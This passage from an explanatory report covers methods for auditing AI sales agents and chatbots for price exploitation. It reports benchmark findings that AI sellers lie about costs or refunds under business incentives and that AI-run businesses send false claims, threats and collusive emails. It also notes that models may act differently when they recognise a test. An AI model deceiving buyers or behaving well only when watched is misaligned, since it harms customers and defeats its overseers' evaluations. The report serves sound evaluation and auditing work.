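Some pairs of accounts should be identical, because the Instacart test shows that a shop may vary prices at random. Suppose the searching accounts see prices $20 higher than their partners on average. If identical accounts also often differ by $20, a handful of pairs is weak evidence that searching raised the price. Over hundreds of pairs, the random differences mostly cancel out, but the effect of a cue that raises prices remains.

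Tests that use new accounts can miss personalization that depends on years of purchases. Some cues are also hard to change alone. For example, a different ZIP code may mean a different store with different costs.

Chatbots are harder to audit because their answers vary. Testing them through the programming interface (API) that developers use is quick and lets the auditor choose the model. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) checked whether API tests are a fair substitute for testing the chatbots' websites. They sent 117 real shopping questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and, moments later, to the matching APIs, and repeated everything three times.

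When asked the same question, ChatGPT's website and its API shared an average of only 12% of the web domains they cited, and Gemini's shared 15%. When the researchers repeated questions on the same service, 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, got some answers that called a product "the best" and some that didn't. An auditor should therefore use the same interface as customers and ask each question several times. The researchers were logged out and had no chat history, so a regular user might get different advice.

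### Measuring lost surplus before release

In a laboratory, the evaluator sets the camera's value to each side and so knows the buyer's surplus. The evaluator runs the seller against buyers who have the same $500 limit and differ only in how they respond to an anchor, then compares their average surplus, counting a failed deal as zero. In the earlier camera example, raising the opening price from $460 to $600 cost a buyer who ignored the anchor $70 and a buyer who followed it $91, so the evaluator would attribute the $21 difference to the anchor.

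Evaluators can use the same comparison for fairness appeals, with one buyer who believes any story about costs and another who ignores all such stories. If the seller sets a higher opening price once it has worked out that it is facing the first buyer, it is targeting the weakness, not just benefiting from it.

The evaluator must let the seller choose its own opening price. AgoraBench, the set of simulated markets that Oh and colleagues built, fixes that price in advance, always above the most the buyer would pay. This is a reasonable way to test how buyers cope, but it can't show whether a seller would choose to open that high. Takenami and colleagues' measure of anchoring has a similar limit because it relies on telling the seller to open high.

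Evaluators should also compare prices across buyers. Bergemann and colleagues found that buyers paid more when they put up less resistance to the strongest sellers. If two buyers with the same $500 limit pay $410 and $480 for the same camera, the difference can't reflect how much they value it. The test should include both cheap and expensive goods, because weaker models in the same study did well only when the buyer's and seller's limits were far apart.

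Evaluators need to score honesty separately from prices. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1.04 out of 4 on the honesty scale used by Miceli-Barone and colleagues when it knew both sides' price limits and the buyer didn't. A score of 0 means outright lies, and 1.04 is close to the score for statements that are misleading but technically true. Yet the seller got only 28% of the surplus. An evaluator who looked only at prices would have called it harmless. The honesty score alone might have led them to assume that its buyers were losing money.

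### Checking claims against the record

A false statement about costs or stock could be a lie or a mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark that separates the two. In a typical case, a customer is entitled to a refund that the company would rather not pay. Before the conversation, the evaluator asks the model a neutral question about what the policy requires. The conversation counts only if the model answers correctly.

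Each case then runs as an honest control, with a private business incentive, and with an explicit instruction to lie. A second model judges the transcript and must quote the exact false statement. Across 18 models, agents lied in about a quarter of scored conversations with only the incentive and in about 69% when instructed. With only the incentive, GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more than half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% to 16% of cases under the incentive and in more than 85% when instructed, so a test that orders a model to lie is a poor guide to what it would do with only a sales target.

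KnownLieBench covers refunds, deposits and bills rather than prices, but its method would transfer easily. An evaluator could state in the camera seller's prompt that shipping costs rose by $10, that the wholesale price fell by $30 and that nobody else has asked about the camera. The evaluator would first check that the model can work out that its costs have fallen overall, then give it a profit goal and count false claims such as "our costs have gone up" or "another buyer is interested".

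*DecepEval* (2026) groups the conditions that may encourage deception into pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict, and evaluators could vary these too. In the camera sale, they could be a threat to replace the agent, a bonus for a high price, a buyer who can't check the stock, and an instruction to be honest alongside a demanding sales target.

An evaluator who only counts false statements will miss a seller that truthfully mentions a $10 rise in shipping but leaves out its other cost changes. The evaluator could also ask buyers afterwards whether they thought the seller's costs had gone up or down overall, and compare their answers with the seller's actual costs.

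The record also has to be accurate to the minute. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI-run businesses in a competitive version of Vending-Bench. The researchers used a language model to classify each email, a program to compare its factual claims with the simulator's logs, and a further step to look for intent in the sender's recorded reasoning. They flagged 12.6% of the emails for false claims, manipulation, threats or collusion, although the agents' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade this.

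Most claims about cash balances had to be left out because the balances changed during the day, and checking the claims against a single logged figure made honest statements look false. A seller's claim that there are "only two left" poses the same problem, since it can be true at noon and false by evening.

Regulators and evaluators can detect some tricks from price patterns without reading messages. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) includes simulated suppliers programmed to cheat. Those that cheated in the negotiation itself conceded 0.8% to 1.7% of the reference price with each counteroffer, while honest suppliers conceded 3.9% to 9.9%. But suppliers programmed to ship too little or send defective stock conceded about 4.4%, which is within the honest range.

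### What manipulation benchmarks leave out

The best-known benchmarks provide little evidence about whether buyers overpay. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for dark patterns, which are designs that push users towards things they didn't intend. Its 660 prompts cover brand bias, attempts to keep users engaged, sycophancy, pretending to be human, harmful content, and "sneaking". None of these six categories concerns price, so a model could pass every test and still invent a past price for a camera.

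Sales benchmarks can reward sales that leave the buyer worse off. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) presents SalesLLM, a benchmark with 1,805 scenarios in consumer goods and financial services. According to *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), half of the score is the customer's estimated intention to buy and half is a rating of the model's selling. Persuading someone to pay $520 for a camera they value at $500 would count as a success.

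The largest study with people is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). In it, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements after either chatting with Gemini 3 Pro or reading a set of cards. One version of the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, including guilt, fear and false urgency. Another had the same hidden goal, but its instructions ruled out deception and didn't mention the tactics.

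In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the first version contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% from the second. Yet the first version was often no better at changing people's minds, and appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change. Counting tactics in a transcript therefore doesn't measure harm. The results also differed between subject areas and countries, so they can't replace a test on shoppers, and the study didn't measure what people paid for a product against what it was worth to them.

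*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) notes that most general audit tools don't take into account an item's condition and price or the marketplace's rules, all of which can affect whether a shopping agent's answer is a failure.

### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose a shop's current seller makes false cost claims in 10% of conversations, and an evaluator wants to know whether a version trained for profit does so in 15%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The approximate number of conversations needed with each version is:

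*(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

The first two numbers come from the 5% and 80% standards, and *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680.

| Rates to tell apart | Conversations with each version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
| 10% and 12% | About 3,800 |
| 1% and 1.5% | About 7,700 |

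KnownLieBench scores 64 conversations for each model at one level of customer trust. By this standard, 64 conversations per version could reliably distinguish a 10% rate from a higher one only if the higher rate were at least about 29%.

Evaluators often need more conversations than this. If the judge misses a fifth of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of honest conversations, the measured gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.9, and the evaluator needs about 1,070 conversations with each version. Repeating the same few products also adds less information than using new ones. Running this many conversations is manageable with simulated buyers but expensive with human ones.

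A regulator may not need statistics to open a case, because a single transcript with one false claim about a past price can be enough. Large samples are for comparisons, such as testing whether new training made a seller less honest.

### Looking inside the company

An investigator with legal powers can ask for the seller's prompts, its training rewards and the logs of its experiments. The prompts are the easiest to interpret. An instruction to say that stock is low, regardless of how much is left, is strong evidence against the shop. The absence of such instructions is weaker evidence in the shop's favor, because the seller can learn tactics in training that aren't in the prompt.

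A reward for revenue is weak evidence of intent, because nearly every shop wants revenue and an honest sale earns the same reward as a dishonest one. Examining a model's internals doesn't yet establish intent either. KnownLieBench searched two models' internals for a signal of whether a customer was entitled to something. In both, the signal was weaker when the prompt told the model to deny the claim, but only one model clearly distinguished entitled customers from others before it answered. The paper warns against treating such signals as direct measures of belief or intent.

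An investigator can learn more from what the staff knew and did than from the reward. For example, the staff may have seen that the most profitable version made false cost claims in 15% of conversations and released it anyway.

Investigators with access to a seller's experiment logs can check things that outside auditors can't. According to Groundwork Collaborative, Instacart told retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." Outsiders couldn't confirm that the company had assigned those shoppers at random. With the logs, an investigator could check whether income or past purchases predicted who saw the higher prices, and whether the company had ever offered each item at its "original" price.

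Logs can also show how much a tactic earned. If a shop showed "only two left" to a random half of its visitors, an investigator can compare what the two halves bought and paid, then check stock records to see whether the message was true at the time. The comparison is harder when an algorithm adjusts prices continuously, because there may be no clean comparison group. The company may also not have kept the records.

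Evaluators' access depends on the law. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that this brings independent audits and gives researchers access to data. The designation doesn't cover a chatbot on a camera shop's own website.

### Simulated buyers and models that recognize tests

Simulated buyers are cheap but too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were more cooperative than people, gave out information earlier and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake.

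The main risk of an extreme opening offer is that the buyer leaves, so a test of anchoring needs simulated buyers who walk away when real ones would. In the earlier example, the $600 opening paid off only if at least 53 of every 100 buyers stayed. The title of *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulators with real purchase outcomes, describes the problem. A test with buyers who never leave would exaggerate both the seller's profit and the price people would accept. Results can also depend on the choice of simulator. Tannenbaum notes that, on SalesLLM's English scenarios, models' scores with two different simulated customers had a correlation of only 0.24.

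Evaluators can check their simulations with a smaller experiment on people. They tell each participant that the camera is worth $500 and pay them the difference between $500 and the agreed price. This gives the participant a real reason to bargain, and the evaluator still knows the surplus.

The seller may also realize that it is being tested. In one of several measurements collected in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), internal signs of recognizing a test appeared in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. This recognition could make a sales test understate or overstate exploitation. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains, a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it can tell that nobody will get hurt.

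Researchers don't agree on how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little change in behavior when reasoning models said they were in a test. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. For an AI seller, the most direct check is to compare its rate of false claims in the test with its rate in a sample of real sales conversations.

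### Asking buyers afterwards

Buyers' satisfaction is a poor measure of harm, as the nearly identical fairness ratings in Project Deal suggest. Simulated buyers' ratings are an even worse measure because they are higher than people's. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's overall performance by 18% of the scale.

Returns and complaints also fail to reveal some exploitation. Tannenbaum tested Javo, a sales agent from the author's own company, on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors, some of whom saw no agent. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10%, while returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits set in advance. Those checks could catch an invented feature, or a camera that doesn't fit the buyer's lenses, but they would not detect that a satisfied customer had paid $450 instead of $400.

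Regret after disclosure comes closer to measuring the harm. The evaluator tells buyers how the seller influenced them, offers to reverse the purchase, and counts how many accept. Buyers from an honest seller get the same offer, because some people change their minds anyway. If 15% of the first group and 6% of the second accept, the 9-percentage-point difference roughly measures how many bought because of something they object to. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, disclosure changed some people's minds.

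The measure can miss people who still believe the sales pitch, or who would rather keep an overpriced camera than start looking again. It can also overcount, since a buyer may feel cheated by a fair price. For example, someone who paid $400 may well want to cancel after learning that the owner would have taken $300. Evaluators can learn more by telling buyers that the rival bidder never existed and asking whether they would still have paid the same price.
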